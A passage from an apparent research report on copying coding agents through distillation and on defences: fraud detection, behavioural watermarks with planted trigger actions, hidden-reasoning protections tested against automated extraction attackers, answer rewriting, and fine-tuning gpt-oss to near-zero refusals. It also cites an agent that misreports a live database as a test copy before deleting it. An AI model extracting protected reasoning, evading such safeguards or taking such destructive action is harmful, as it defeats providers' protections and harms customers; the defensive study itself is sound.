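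Copiers can also move to another provider. IBTimes UK cites a report by The Information that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra for their latest models, and sources who said that Anthropic's restrictions had pushed them towards OpenAI. The sources are anonymous, and nobody has published logs confirming their account. If it is true, Anthropic's restrictions moved some of the copying to a competitor.

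### Why most flagged accounts may be honest

When fraudulent accounts are rare, even a good detector can flag mostly honest ones. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 5,000 are fraudulent, and a detector that catches 95% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 4,750 fraudulent accounts and 9,950 honest ones. The detector would classify 99% of all accounts correctly, but only 32% of the accounts it flagged would be fraudulent.

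These numbers are invented, but the problem is general. To catch 95% of the fraud and have 95% of its flags be correct, this provider would have to cut its false alarms from 1 in 100 honest accounts to about 1 in 4,000.

The mistakes would also fall unevenly on honest customers. Suppose that 20,000 of them run coding agents day and night and account for half of the false alarms. About one in four of them would then be flagged, compared with one in 200 of the other honest customers. The programmers who depend most on the agent would therefore be the most likely to lose it in the middle of a project. The advisory also suggests quietly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, so an honest customer who was wrongly flagged might get worse code and never learn why.

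A provider can reduce the harm to honest users by treating a flag as a reason to investigate further. If a separate check on the 14,700 flagged accounts confirmed 90% of the fraudulent ones and wrongly confirmed 5% of the honest ones, 4,275 fraudulent accounts and about 500 honest ones would remain flagged, so about 90% of the remaining flags would be correct. This holds only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. An honest user flagged for nonstop use will still look like a copier to a second test that also measures usage.

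### Identity checks and shared indicators

Identity checks can supply a different kind of evidence. Anthropic has strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says copiers most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. OpenAI tightened its signup controls after the July campaign, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. The joint advisory also recommends stronger verification.

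These checks make each new account more expensive, which matters most to a copier who needs thousands. They also burden honest students and small start-ups, who may have few documents to offer. They work only where the provider signs up its own customers, not where a cloud company or reseller does.

Companies that share indicators can uncover a copying campaign that looks like isolated activity to each of them. An advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI describes systems that switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. If a campaign were spread evenly over five services, each would receive only a fifth of its traffic. According to Help Net Security, the advisory wants companies to share IP addresses, domains, the third-party services involved, and the volume and timing of queries.

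OpenAI already gives other model providers indicators of compromise, meaning technical traces that can identify the same operators elsewhere. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI also shared its July findings with the Frontier Model Forum and through government channels, and that it worked with third-party providers to disrupt accounts that had reached its models through their services.

Companies that share indicators of copying can also spread mistakes. An honest customer and a copier may use the same proxy IP address, so one company's false alarm could lead several others to block the honest customer. Companies can limit this by using a shared indicator as a reason to check an account rather than close it.

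### Copying that leaves no trace in the traffic

Some copiers never contact the provider. SenseTime, for example, allegedly bought other people's conversations with Claude. Those people may have been programmers doing their own work at normal hours on accounts they paid for. If so, their activity would have shown no signs of copying for a detector to flag.

Coding agents make it especially easy for a customer to save months of sessions and sell or publish them later, because the customer's harness already holds most of each trajectory. The provider could ban resale in its terms and might find an advertisement for the data, but it would see nothing wrong in its traffic logs.

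The provider is also unlikely to notice indirect copying through another developer's open-weight model. In both cases, the only remaining evidence is in the records or the finished student model.

### Why watermarks on words fade

A watermark is a pattern that readers don't notice but the owner of a secret key can detect. In the usual kind for text, the key divides the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured words at each position, and the provider makes the model slightly more likely to choose the favoured ones. If the key favours half the vocabulary, a thousand words of ordinary text will contain about 500 favoured words. Marked text might contain 600, a count that ordinary text would almost never reach by chance.

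An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents*, explain why watermarking text by nudging each token works poorly for agents. An agent writes many tokens for each tool call, and nudging them mostly changes how the call is written and hardly affects which call the agent makes. A command to open login.py must also contain that exact name, which leaves little room for a watermark.

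An agent's reasoning would carry the strongest mark, because that is where the agent has the most freedom to choose its words, but providers try to keep copiers from getting that reasoning. An and colleagues cite a survey of 29 commercial agent platforms in which 83% showed only the agent's final actions and concealed its reasoning and intermediate tokens. A copier who collects mostly commands and edits therefore gets little of the mark.

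### Marking the choice between equivalent steps

A behavioural watermark puts the pattern into the agent's choice of actions. This suits distillation because students tend to copy their teachers' working habits.

AGENTWM, a method described by both An and colleagues and Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRo-Mark*, uses the fact that an agent can often reach the same result in several ways. To find where a program defines a function, for example, an agent could search the whole project for its name, or list the files and open the likeliest one. The method works as follows:

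1. The provider finds sets of tool-call sequences that do the same job.
2. For each customer, it secretly selects some of the sequences in each set.
3. When the agent serves that customer, the provider makes it favour the selected sequences.
4. A copier who trains a student on that customer's sessions also trains it on these preferences.
5. The provider gives the suspected student tasks in which the same choices arise, and compares how often it picks each sequence with how often the marked agent does.

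For the comparison, AGENTWM uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the measure from 0 to 1 that Oderinwale also used to compare agents. For two distributions P and Q, it is

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(x) · log₂(P(x) / M(x)) + ½ Σ Q(x) · log₂(Q(x) / M(x))

where x runs over the equivalent sequences and M(x) is the average of P(x) and Q(x).

Suppose an agent can find the function in two ways, and an unmarked agent uses each half the time. The provider makes its agent search the project 80% of the time for one customer, and a suspected student does so 70% of the time. The student's divergence is about 0.010 from the marked agent and about 0.030 from the unmarked agent. The student is closer to the marked agent, as expected if it learned from that customer's records.

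The strength of this evidence depends on the number of observations. If the 70% came from 14 choices out of 20, an unmarked agent would score at least as high by luck about 6% of the time. If it came from 140 choices out of 200, that would happen less than once in a million times. The provider can gather evidence faster by marking several choices at once. Ten independent choices between two options give 1,024 possible patterns, so the provider could also give many customers different marks and work out whose sessions the copier used.

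In principle, the mark doesn't reduce the agent's performance, because every available sequence completes the task. In practice, one sequence may take more calls than another with the same result, or show the agent less useful information along the way. Zou and colleagues argue that any method that interferes with an agent's normal decisions will struggle to preserve its performance exactly.

### Marks in the records and in the order of actions

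ActHook marks a collection of training records, whereas AGENTWM marks a working agent. *TrajMark* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as planting a secretly activated behaviour in the records and later looking for it in a trained agent. The owner adds an unnecessary but harmless action to records that contain a secret trigger. An agent trained on them may learn to perform the action whenever the trigger appears.

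For example, the action might be reading the project's licence file, and the trigger an unusual phrase in the task. The owner would give a suspected student 50 tasks containing the phrase. If unmarked agents read the licence file in 2% of tasks, the owner would expect one case. Ten or more would occur by chance in about one in 20 million such tests. The owner could run the same tasks without the phrase to check that the student doesn't often read the licence file anyway.

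A planted action serves no purpose in the task, so developers who discard unjustified steps, as in *From Patches to Trajectories*, may remove it without knowing that it is a mark.

SeqWM, the method that An and colleagues propose, hides the mark in the order of actions. At each step, a secret key and the agent's last few actions together determine which of the possible next actions to favour. After a search followed by opening a file, for example, the key might favour running a test. After two edits it might favour something else. The agent's probability for an action b changes from P(b) to

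P′(b) = P(b) · exp(γ · s(b) / m) / Z

Here m is the number of separate favoured sets that the key produces at each step, s(b) is how many of them contain the action b, γ is the strength of the mark, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. An and colleagues set γ to 2 in one set of tests. At that strength, an agent equally inclined towards two actions, one in every set and the other in none, will choose the first 88% of the time. The push will usually be weaker, because few actions will be in every set or in none.

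To check a record, the owner counts the actions that the key favoured, given the actions just before them, and then repeats the count with many random keys. An unmarked record has a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring higher with the real key than with all of 999 random ones, so the owner can set the false-alarm rate in advance. In tests on three sets of agent tasks, unmarked sequences scored within 1.74% of what chance predicts.

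This design works well even with incomplete records. In an older method that chooses which actions to favour by step number, deleting the tenth action renumbers all the later ones and ruins most of the evidence. In SeqWM, a deletion spoils only the evidence from the deleted action and from later steps whose recent history included it. If the key uses the last three actions, deleting 5 actions from a 100-action record spoils at most 20 of the 97 pieces of evidence. An and colleagues report reliable detection on several benchmarks while preserving the agents' usefulness.

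SeqWM's detector decides whether a marked agent produced a given sequence of actions. It could recognise a student only if the student had also learned the marked agent's hidden preferences. If there are ten kinds of action and each preference depends on the previous two actions, there are only 100 histories to learn from, and a large collection of records would contain each many times. If each preference depends on the previous four, there are 10,000 histories, and the student would see many of them too rarely to learn the preference.

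TrajMark, by Zeng and colleagues, marks coding records with a six-bit label. An agent can read a file in different ways, such as opening all of it or only part, and software around the agent changes some of these reads from one form to the other. Each selected file name corresponds to an equation about the label, and the form of the read supplies the answer. Six independent equations are enough to recover the label, and further ones serve as a check.

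Zeng and colleagues tested this with three coding agents and three language models. They recovered the correct label in all 27 groups of unedited records. A second layer adds read-only commands that let someone with the key check whether anyone has changed the record. It detected 95.5% to 100% of single edits to the parts it protects. The agents solved 26.9% of tasks on the first attempt with the marks and 26.3% without them.

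A provider that found a batch of coding sessions for sale could use this to test whether its own agent had produced them and for which deployment. But six bits allow only 64 labels, and Zeng and colleagues caution that recovering a label does not identify the source of every record in a batch. The tests covered released records, so they don't show whether a student model would inherit the mark.

Zou and colleagues' own method, LoRo-Mark, is meant to detect a company passing off another provider's agent as its own, much as Anthropic says Moonshot did with some customers' requests. The owner sends the suspected service a task with a secret code hidden in ordinary details such as a date or budget. If the service is using the owner's agent, the code triggers a marked sequence of actions. Ordinary tasks don't trigger the mark, and Zou and colleagues measured no loss of performance on them. But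 because ordinary sessions contain no mark for a student model to learn, the method can expose a service that relays requests to the agent but not a model trained on those sessions.

### Fingerprints that nobody planted

A provider could instead look for habits that its agent already has. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called LIDAR. It uses three pairs of coding tasks designed to show whether an agent checks its edits, how it recovers from a temporary failure, and what it does when a test contradicts the specification. The six resulting trajectories form a fingerprint, which LIDAR compares with fingerprints from known models.

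Wang and colleagues tested LIDAR on 24 models from eight families in three harnesses. When the answer had to be one of the 24, LIDAR identified the right model 91% to 99% of the time, depending on the harness, compared with about 4% for guessing. When the test included models without a reference, LIDAR also had to detect whether each model had one. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on models with and without references, was then about 80%. LIDAR needed separate references for each harness.

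LIDAR is meant to check whether a service runs the model it advertises. A distilled student is a different model from its teacher, so LIDAR might match it to the teacher or to something else, or label it unknown. Wang and colleagues don't claim that a match shows shared parameters, and they cite work in which a provider tuned a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint.

Oderinwale's comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its student comes closer to a test for copying, but it covered only one pair, already known to be teacher and student. Before accusing anyone, a provider would need to know how often unrelated agents are this similar. As more developers train on the same public trajectories, unrelated agents will probably become more alike, so natural fingerprints may become less useful as evidence.

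### What a match would prove

The owner of a planted mark can calculate how likely a match is by chance, but must allow for the number of tests. A provider that checked 200 unrelated models with a 1% false-alarm rate would expect two false matches. Account detection has the same base-rate problem, and in both cases the remedy is to treat a match as a reason for a stricter test.

A genuine match would show that the suspected model learned, directly or indirectly, from marked records, but not who collected them. The developer might have run fraudulent accounts, bought the records from a vendor, or trained on the output of another student that had inherited the mark. A mark specific to one customer would identify the account the records came from, but the account's owner might have published them. A match also would not show how much skill the student gained.

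Finding no match would prove even less, because a developer may mix the marked records with a lot of other data. Suppose the marked records make up 5% of a student's examples of a choice, and the student reproduces the average of those examples. In the earlier example, it would search the project 51.5% of the time instead of 50%. The owner would need about 6,000 observed choices to have an even chance of detecting this at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with about 34 for the student that searched 70% of the time.

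Convincing outsiders is harder still. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who holds TrajMark's key can produce a valid mark for any label, so the owner could have forged a marked record. A finished open-weight model is better evidence, because outsiders who have the key can run the test themselves. A provider could strengthen its case by giving the key to an independent body before the suspected model came out, which would show that the provider didn't choose the key afterwards to fit the model's habits.

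No provider has publicly reported planting a behavioural watermark in its commercial agent and then finding it in a competitor's model. An and colleagues ran their experiments on open-weight models. Anthropic says it uses "behavioral fingerprinting", but this means recognising copiers' patterns in its API traffic. The closest public case involving a commercial model is the outside testing of Kimi K3, which relied on K3's apparent memory of Claude's and GPT's hidden reasoning, not on a planted watermark.

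## Can an agent's output be made less useful for training?

A behavioural watermark can help a provider show that somebody copied its agent, but it doesn't make the copy less capable. Anti-distillation changes the agent's output to try to limit what a student model learns from it, with little loss to ordinary users. This is unusually hard with coding agents, because customers need almost everything the agent writes.

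### What the customer's machine needs

The harness on the customer's computer runs the tool calls, so the provider has to send every command and edit in full. A slightly reworded command may not run, and an edit with one wrong character can break the program. The customer also sees every tool result, often before the provider does. The harness doesn't need the agent's reasoning, so the reasoning is the only large part of the trajectory that the provider can withhold.

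A provider could protect its agent much better by running the tools on its own computers and returning only the finished patch, which reveals little about how the agent works. But the customer would have to hand over the project's files, and could no longer watch the commands or stop a dangerous one. Many jobs also need things that only the customer's machine can reach, such as an internal database.

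### Hiding the reasoning

The Frontier Model Forum counts the extraction of a model's written reasoning among the most urgent forms of adversarial distillation. OpenAI shows customers only summaries of its models' reasoning and explains that the full version can contain information the final answer leaves out.

Hiding an agent's reasoning is more complicated than hiding a chatbot's. Each tool result reaches the model in a new request, so fixing one bug may take a hundred requests, and the model works better if it can consult its reasoning from earlier ones. OpenAI lets the customer's software carry that reasoning between requests in an encrypted form that the model can use but the customer can't read. The earlier protections sometimes failed, and The Tribune reports that OpenAI has since fixed a weakness in them.

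OpenAI introduced stronger protections with GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. It trained the models to refuse requests for their reasoning. Classifiers look for such requests and for leaked reasoning in the output. O'Shei notes that they also check the contents of each tool call before the customer receives it. The API ties reasoning to the conversation that produced it and discards it if someone changes an earlier message. IT之家 adds that older models with weaker protections can't read the new models' reasoning.

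To test the changes, OpenAI used automated attackers that adapt to the model's responses. Asianet Newsable reports how often the attackers succeeded on average.

| What the attacker tried to recover | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

At these rates, a copier who wants 10,000 pieces of reasoning from earlier requests would need about 18,500 attempts against the older model and 5 million against the newer one. For current requests, the copier would need about 44,000 attempts against the older model and 1.1 million against the newer one. Each extra attempt costs money and gives the provider another chance to notice the copying.

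These are OpenAI's own figures, and according to OKdiario they are averages over six attacker models. An average of 0.2% could mean that every attacker almost always failed, or that five always failed and one succeeded 1.2% of the time, in which case a copier would use that one. OpenAI also described some of the July operators' methods as new, and a test can't cover methods that nobody has thought of yet.

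The test measures how often reasoning leaks, not how much a student loses without it. OpenAI's student trained on exact reasoning kept its lead only at the largest budget, and Ahmad and colleagues' best student did well without reasoning. Even perfectly protecting the reasoning could therefore leave a copier with good training data.

### Making the text a worse lesson

A provider that does show its model's reasoning can try to change the text so that imitating it does the student harm. Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025, does this while the model is choosing its words. As Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, describe it, the method steers the teacher towards tokens that would increase the student's errors on later tasks. In simplified form, the teacher's probability for a token v changes from P(v) to

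P′(v) = P(v) · exp(λ · h(v)) / Z

where h(v) estimates how much a student's loss on those tasks would rise if it trained on v, λ sets the strength, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula has the same shape as the one for the SeqWM watermark, but it favours harmful tokens instead of a secret pattern. The provider can't see the copier's student, so it has to estimate h with a stand-in model.

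Applying the formula can make the teacher's own output worse. Suppose the teacher gives one token a probability of 70% and another 30%, and that λ · h is 0 for the likelier token and 1 for the other. The probabilities become 46% and 54%, so the teacher writes its second choice more than half the time. That choice may be a harmless synonym in a sentence of explanation, but in a file name it probably refers to the wrong file.

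Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, write that antidistillation sampling often produces unnatural or incoherent text and makes the teacher markedly less accurate when it is strong enough to hurt the student. They also describe an alternative called DOGe, which retrains the teacher's last layer so that the teacher's text is harder to learn from. That text is sometimes unnatural too, and the provider can't adjust the strength without retraining.

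Ma and colleagues let the teacher finish and then have another model rewrite its reasoning. They want the rewriting to meet two conditions:

A(student, original) − A(student, rewritten) > δ

A(teacher, original) − A(teacher, rewritten) ≤ ε

Here A is accuracy on a set of test questions, and a student's accuracy depends on which version of the text it trained on. The provider wants the student's loss δ to be large and the teacher's loss ε to be small. The rewritten text must also stay coherent and keep its correct answer, so a copier can't easily spot and discard it.

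In their most effective version, a language model proposes several rewriting instructions, and the researchers train small stand-in students on text rewritten under each. An instruction scores higher the more it lowers the students' accuracy, and the model uses the scores to propose better instructions. Students trained on the rewritten text scored below 20% on two sets of math problems, GSM8K and MATH. The method reduced student accuracy by up to 61.3%, with larger drops for more capable students. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH.

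A frontier model probably wouldn't see the same rise. Ma and colleagues explain that the rewriting model corrected the teacher's mistakes, but their rewriter had 120 billion parameters and their teacher had 7 billion. The provider of a leading model has no far stronger model to do the rewriting, and a weaker one might add mistakes.

Accuracy also measures only whether the final answer is right. A customer who reads the reasoning to see how the model reached the answer would be reading text written to mislead models trained on it. The experiments covered written problem-solving, without code or agents. In a coding session, rewriting could change the reasoning but not the commands or edits.

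### Changing the randomness instead

Diao and colleagues tried to avoid the downside for users by leaving the teacher's probabilities unchanged. Their method, LADS, instead controls the seeds, which are the starting values a computer uses to generate random numbers. A language model uses those numbers to pick each token partly by chance.

The provider groups requests by meaning and counts how many each account has made in each group. The group and the count determine the random seed. If ten accounts each ask for a function that sorts a list, and it is the first such request from each, all ten get the same random numbers and probably very similar functions. A customer who asks ten times from one account still gets ten independent answers, as they would without the defence. The method therefore targets copiers who spread their requests over many accounts, as the campaigns that Anthropic reported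 did.

In the simplest version, which ignores the content of the requests, a copier with K accounts that each make T requests collects K × T answers but only T different ones. In statistical learning theory, a common bound on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data shrinks with the square root of the number of independent examples. The bound is therefore

C / √(KT) without the defence, and C / √T with it

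where C is a constant. With 100 accounts making 1,000 requests each, the copier has 100,000 answers but only 1,000 independent ones, and the bound is ten times as large. In the full version, the loss is large only if the copier's requests fall into far fewer groups than it has accounts.

Diao and colleagues tested LADS with a large Qwen model as the teacher. They wrote ten versions of every question to imitate a copier who sends similar requests from different accounts, and assigned similar requests the same seed 70% of the time to allow for sorting errors. HumanEval, their only coding test, consists of short Python functions.

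| Test | Student | Untrained | Trained on ordinary answers | Trained on LADS answers | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 43.6 | 73.4 | 62.7 | 36% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math 7B | 23.7 | 73.2 | 60.1 | 26% |
| MATH | Llama 3.1 8B | 13.5 | 28.2 | 22.5 | 39% |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math 7B | 6.2 | 32.7 | 27.6 | 19% |
| HumanEval | Qwen2.5 7B | 56.7 | 72.0 | 65.2 | 44% |

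The defence cut the students' gains by between a fifth and just under half, with the largest proportional cut on code. That is a useful delay for a defence that doesn't degrade any single customer's answers, though most students still kept well over half of their gains.

LADS would probably be less effective on agent sessions than in the experiment, which supplied ten near-duplicates of every question. Diao and colleagues point out that shared random numbers have little effect when the requests differ a lot. Two agents repairing different projects send different files and test results with every request, so their answers would differ even with the same seed. LADS might still reduce the variety when a copier has the agent attempt the same issue many times, but Li and colleagues found that such attempts were largely repetitive anyway.

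### Why code is the hardest case

Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, compared nine defences under the same conditions. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters answered 10,000 prompts, and a Qwen model with 7 billion trained on the answers after each defence had altered them. Jiang paraphrased the answers at three strengths, replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of them with plausible wrong ones, cut them off after 512 or 1,024 tokens, or removed the reasoning. The measure of success is

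E = (score of the student trained on altered answers) / (score of the student trained on unaltered answers)

so 1 means that the defence did nothing. The table gives E on three benchmarks for the strongest version of each defence. The last column shows the average share of its own score that the teacher lost, which indicates the harm to customers.

| Defence | Mathematics | Code | Conversation | Teacher's average loss |
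|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest paraphrasing | 1.024 | 0.986 | 1.026 | 7.0% |
| 30% wrong answers | 0.982 | 1.026 | 0.930 | 9.8% |
| 512-token limit | 0.950 | 1.020 | 0.988 | 4.6% |
| Reasoning removed | 0.463 | 1.026 | 0.944 | 31.1% |

Removing the reasoning was the only defence with a substantial effect, and only on mathematics, where it cut the student's score from 67.8% to 31.4%. In the other 26 combinations of defence and benchmark, the student scored between 0.930 and 1.026 times as much as a student trained on unaltered answers. On code, the student trained on unaltered answers solved about 150 of 164 problems, and no defence changed that number by more than four, so these differences are probably noise.

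In the mathematics experiment, removing the reasoning cut the teacher's own accuracy from 78.4% to 12.6%, although leaving out the working shouldn't change whether the final answer is right. Perhaps the removal often damaged the answer as well. If so, the student learned from damaged answers, and 0.463 overstates the effect of hiding reasoning. A commercial provider that lets its model reason first and then shows only the answer would avoid this loss of accuracy.

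Jiang's measure may also understate the defences' effect on code, because it compares two trained students and ignores what the student could do before training. If the student could already write most of the functions, no defence could have lowered its score much. On HumanEval in LADS, for example, E would be 65.2 / 72.0, or 0.91, which looks like a small effect, yet the student had lost 44% of its gain from training. The finding that defences barely affect code is therefore less secure than it appears.

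Jiang's explanation for the code result is still plausible. Finished code contains the logic of the solution, so a student can learn from it even without an explanation. The code also has to run, which leaves little room for changes that hurt the student without hurting the customer. For code, "removing the reasoning" meant only removing the explanatory comments, and the teacher ran with its separate reasoning mode switched off. The experiment therefore didn't test the kind of hidden reasoning that OpenAI protects.

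A model learns even more from a coding agent's record than from a finished function. Paraphrasing, the mildest of Jiang's defences, can't be used on a command that has to run exactly as written.

Results from mathematics may still be the better guide to the hardest repairs. An agent might read six files and then change one line without its actions showing why it chose that line. A student trained only on the actions has to guess the reason, much as Jiang's student had to guess how the teacher reached a bare answer. Hiding the reasoning might therefore protect an agent's skill at difficult diagnosis much better than its routine habits. That would fit the advantage of exact reasoning at OpenAI's largest budget, but no published test has measured this difference on long repair tasks.

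### Copiers who adapt

Jiang tested only a naive copier, who asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. A copier who knows about a defence can do at least as well, so these results show the most protection a provider should expect. A defence that fails against the naive copier is therefore useless.

The other studies go further to varying degrees. Ma and colleagues tested two kinds of copier who processed the text to recover its value, and both ended up with worse students than the naive copier did. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that a copier who studied LADS might regain some of the lost variety, but they tested only errors in sorting the requests. OpenAI's attackers adapted to the model's responses, but they were trying to extract reasoning, not train a student.

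Real copiers adapt, if Anthropic's account of Z.ai's move to models with weaker safeguards is accurate. A laboratory willing to do that would presumably also test whether a provider's answers were improving its student model, and change its methods if they weren't.

### Redacting records before release

Companies sometimes publish an agent's records so that others can check its work. *REDACT* (Xu, He and Fung, 2026) studies how to do this without revealing the procedures behind the work. The agents in the study used skill files, which are instructions and scripts that an expert writes for a particular kind of task. For example, a drug-screening file might contain the team's scoring formula and its threshold for rejecting a compound.

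The researchers assembled 75 long tasks in seven fields, along with 154 skill files. A language model with access to the files lists the formulas, thresholds, tool choices and checks that need protecting, and a person removes duplicates from the list. Another model then rewrites the record, replacing the listed details with general descriptions but keeping the final output, the evidence of tool use and the order of events.

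To measure leakage, Xu and colleagues gave the published records to other agents and compared their progress on the same tasks with that of agents that had no skill files or had the original ones. The share of the skill files' benefit that the records passed on is

N = (with records − without files) / (with files − without files)

Averaged over six commercial models, agents completed 68.0% of the steps without the files and 76.5% with them, a gain of 8.5 points. Agents that extracted their own instructions from unprotected records completed 73.5%, a gain of 5.5 points, so N is 5.5 / 8.5, or about 65%. Across three ways of reusing the records, N ranged from 44.7% to 67.1%. After redaction, N was below zero for all three, meaning the agents did slightly worse than agents with no records.

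The redacted records kept between 91.0% and 96.6% of the audit evidence, such as final answers and tool names, but also 29.4% of the details that the method was supposed to remove. With Claude Opus 4.6, agents that could look up eight redacted records finished 52.5% of the tasks, compared with 49.8% for agents without records or files and 57.5% for agents with eight unprotected records. By that measure, some skill still leaked. Rewriting without the list of protected details worked much worse. For instructions extracted from the records, N was 51.6% with the same model, compared with −36.6% for the full method.

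The method protects secrets the owner can identify exactly, such as a formula. Copying a coding agent instead puts at risk the habits that make a good programmer, such as reproducing a failure before editing, and these run through the whole record. The agents that reused the records read them as instructions or examples rather than training on them, and Xu and colleagues trained students on records only to test watermarks. Redaction also happens after the work is finished, when a customer who runs the harness already has the unredacted commands.

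Redaction is more promising for records that the customer never held, such as the log of an agent that ran on the provider's computers, or sessions that a company releases for research. For example, a security company could publish evidence that its agent found a flaw but redact the procedure the agent followed.

### What honest customers lose

Hiding an agent's reasoning removes one way to supervise it. O'Shei, a software developer, objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to trace what an agent did during long tasks. He concedes that written reasoning isn't always reliable, but says it is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. Several turns before it tries to delete a database, an agent may write that the database is a test copy when it isn't. A customer who sees only the commands won't learn of the mistake until the deletion command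 arrives.

Customers still get summaries, and the provider can monitor the hidden reasoning. But the provider doesn't know which of a customer's databases matter, and a summary may omit a sentence that would have worried the customer. A more faithful summary is more useful to the customer, but also to anyone trying to copy the agent.

Tying the reasoning to an unchanged conversation has a less visible drawback. Many harnesses shorten or rewrite old messages during long tasks to save space. If the API then discards the reasoning that followed, the agent has to redo it, and the customer pays for the extra tokens.

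LADS would inconvenience fewer people, chiefly researchers who query a model from many accounts. Diao and colleagues suggest that providers give these researchers separate access without the defence. LADS could also affect coworkers. Two programmers at one company who asked for independent opinions on the same design might get nearly the same answer and take the agreement as confirmation.

The harshest proposal comes from the joint advisory, which suggests that providers secretly alter their answers to suspected copiers. In the hypothetical example of a provider with a million accounts, this would harm about two honest customers for each copier. Even after a second, independent check, the provider would still give bad answers to about 500 honest customers.

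The harm is worse with agents because each task depends on a long chain of responses. If the provider spoiled just 1% of its responses, a repair attempt of 58 turns would have a 44% chance of containing at least one bad step, and an attempt of 131 turns would have a 73% chance. The customer's tests would catch some of these, but a subtle change that passed them could put a security flaw into the customer's product, even though the policy is meant to prevent cyberattacks.

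There is also no good evidence that spoiling answers would hurt the copier more than the customer. When Jiang replaced 30% of the answers with wrong ones, the teacher's mathematics score fell from 78.4% to about 60%, while the student's fell only from 67.8% to 66.6%. Spoiling a larger share for flagged accounts might hurt a student more, but customers flagged by mistake would get almost nothing of value.

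Customers can at least see an open restriction. If Anthropic is right that Fable's cyber safeguards made Z.ai give up on that model, limiting a narrow kind of work did more to hinder copying than these experiments suggest a provider could by degrading ordinary coding answers. The restriction also turns away defenders who want help with flaws in their own software, but they can appeal the refusal or use another tool.

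## What can model owners and governments do beyond protecting the API?

A provider that restricts security work can also decide which users get any security help. Developers of open-weight models can test what others could adapt their models to do, and governments can punish copying or limit the computing power available for it. None of these measures breaks all four links in the argument, so it matters which links each one weakens.

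### Vetted access to cyber functions

Under vetted access, a provider checks who a customer is and what security work they do, then gives approved customers a model that refuses less or can do more. OpenAI does this through its Daybreak programme. Its general model GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refuses some security requests, while approved Daybreak customers can use the stronger GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's test of the two GPT-5.6 versions showed that how often models refuse can differ greatly.

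Vetting mainly limits who gets the ability, since a stranger can no longer just ask for a working exploit. It also makes security sessions harder to copy, because the provider approves few customers and knows who they are. Suppose a copier wants 5,000 attempts at security tasks, each 90 turns long, or 450,000 exchanges in total. Spread over 24,000 fraudulent accounts, the number Anthropic counted in February, that is about 19 exchanges per account. Spread over three approved accounts, it is 150,000 per account, which the provider would easily notice.

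If OpenAI is right that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra even on requests that Astra accepts, the restricted model has some attack skill that a student model can't learn from ordinary Astra sessions. But vetting doesn't protect any attack skill that a student can learn from ordinary coding, since anyone can still pay to have Astra fix bugs and save the sessions. Nobody has published a measurement of how much a student gains that way, so it is unclear whether vetting protects most of the attack skill or only the most advanced part. An approved company can also lose its access key, and an employee can save sessions and sell them.

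The main objection to vetting is that withholding a model mostly delays defenders. In Commey's model of attackers and defenders looking for substitutes, defenders are slower. Three months after a company withholds a model from everyone, about 21% of sophisticated attackers would have a substitute but only 16% of defenders. Vetting can reverse this. If the company admits 30% of defenders on the first day (an invented figure), about 41% of defenders would have the model or a substitute after three months, a lead of 20 points over the attackers. After a year, the lead would be only 4 points. The size of the lead depends on how many defenders the company admits, and a town's water utility is unlikely to be among them.

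### Testing what others could make of open weights

A developer that publishes a model's parameters can't vet the people who use them afterwards. Developers used to estimate the possible harm before publishing by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue that refusal rates describe only the released version, which a determined attacker can train further. Before OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, these OpenAI researchers tried to find out how dangerous an expert could make it.

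They assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise and millions of dollars for computing, who could train gpt-oss further but not build its equal from scratch. Further training brought the model's refusals close to zero without harming its abilities. The team then tried to make it as good as possible at attack tasks and compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High for cybersecurity.

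The extra training made little difference. The score on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3 on any of the cyber tests. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints. The team also tried distillation by training gpt-oss on successful attempts from a forerunner of o3, but saw no improvement. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to release the model.

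The study is reassuring about gpt-oss at the time, but less so about open-weight models in general. For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss only with o3, so the study can't show how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already download. They also used simple harnesses, and acknowledge that a more elaborate one, in which an agent delegates tasks to others, might have raised the scores.

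OpenAI's team explained the small gain from extra security training by noting that most of gpt-oss's failures had little to do with security. The model managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up too soon on promising approaches. The extra training didn't fix these weaknesses, but the trajectories of a better coding agent contain many examples of avoiding them. A copier who trained gpt-oss on such trajectories might therefore improve its attack skill more than OpenAI's team did, although the failed attempt at distillation is a reason for doubt.

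A worst-case test can also go out of date, because the parameters stay public while training data improves. For example, a developer that tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with only SWE-Gym's data would have underestimated its later repair score by a factor of three. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued.

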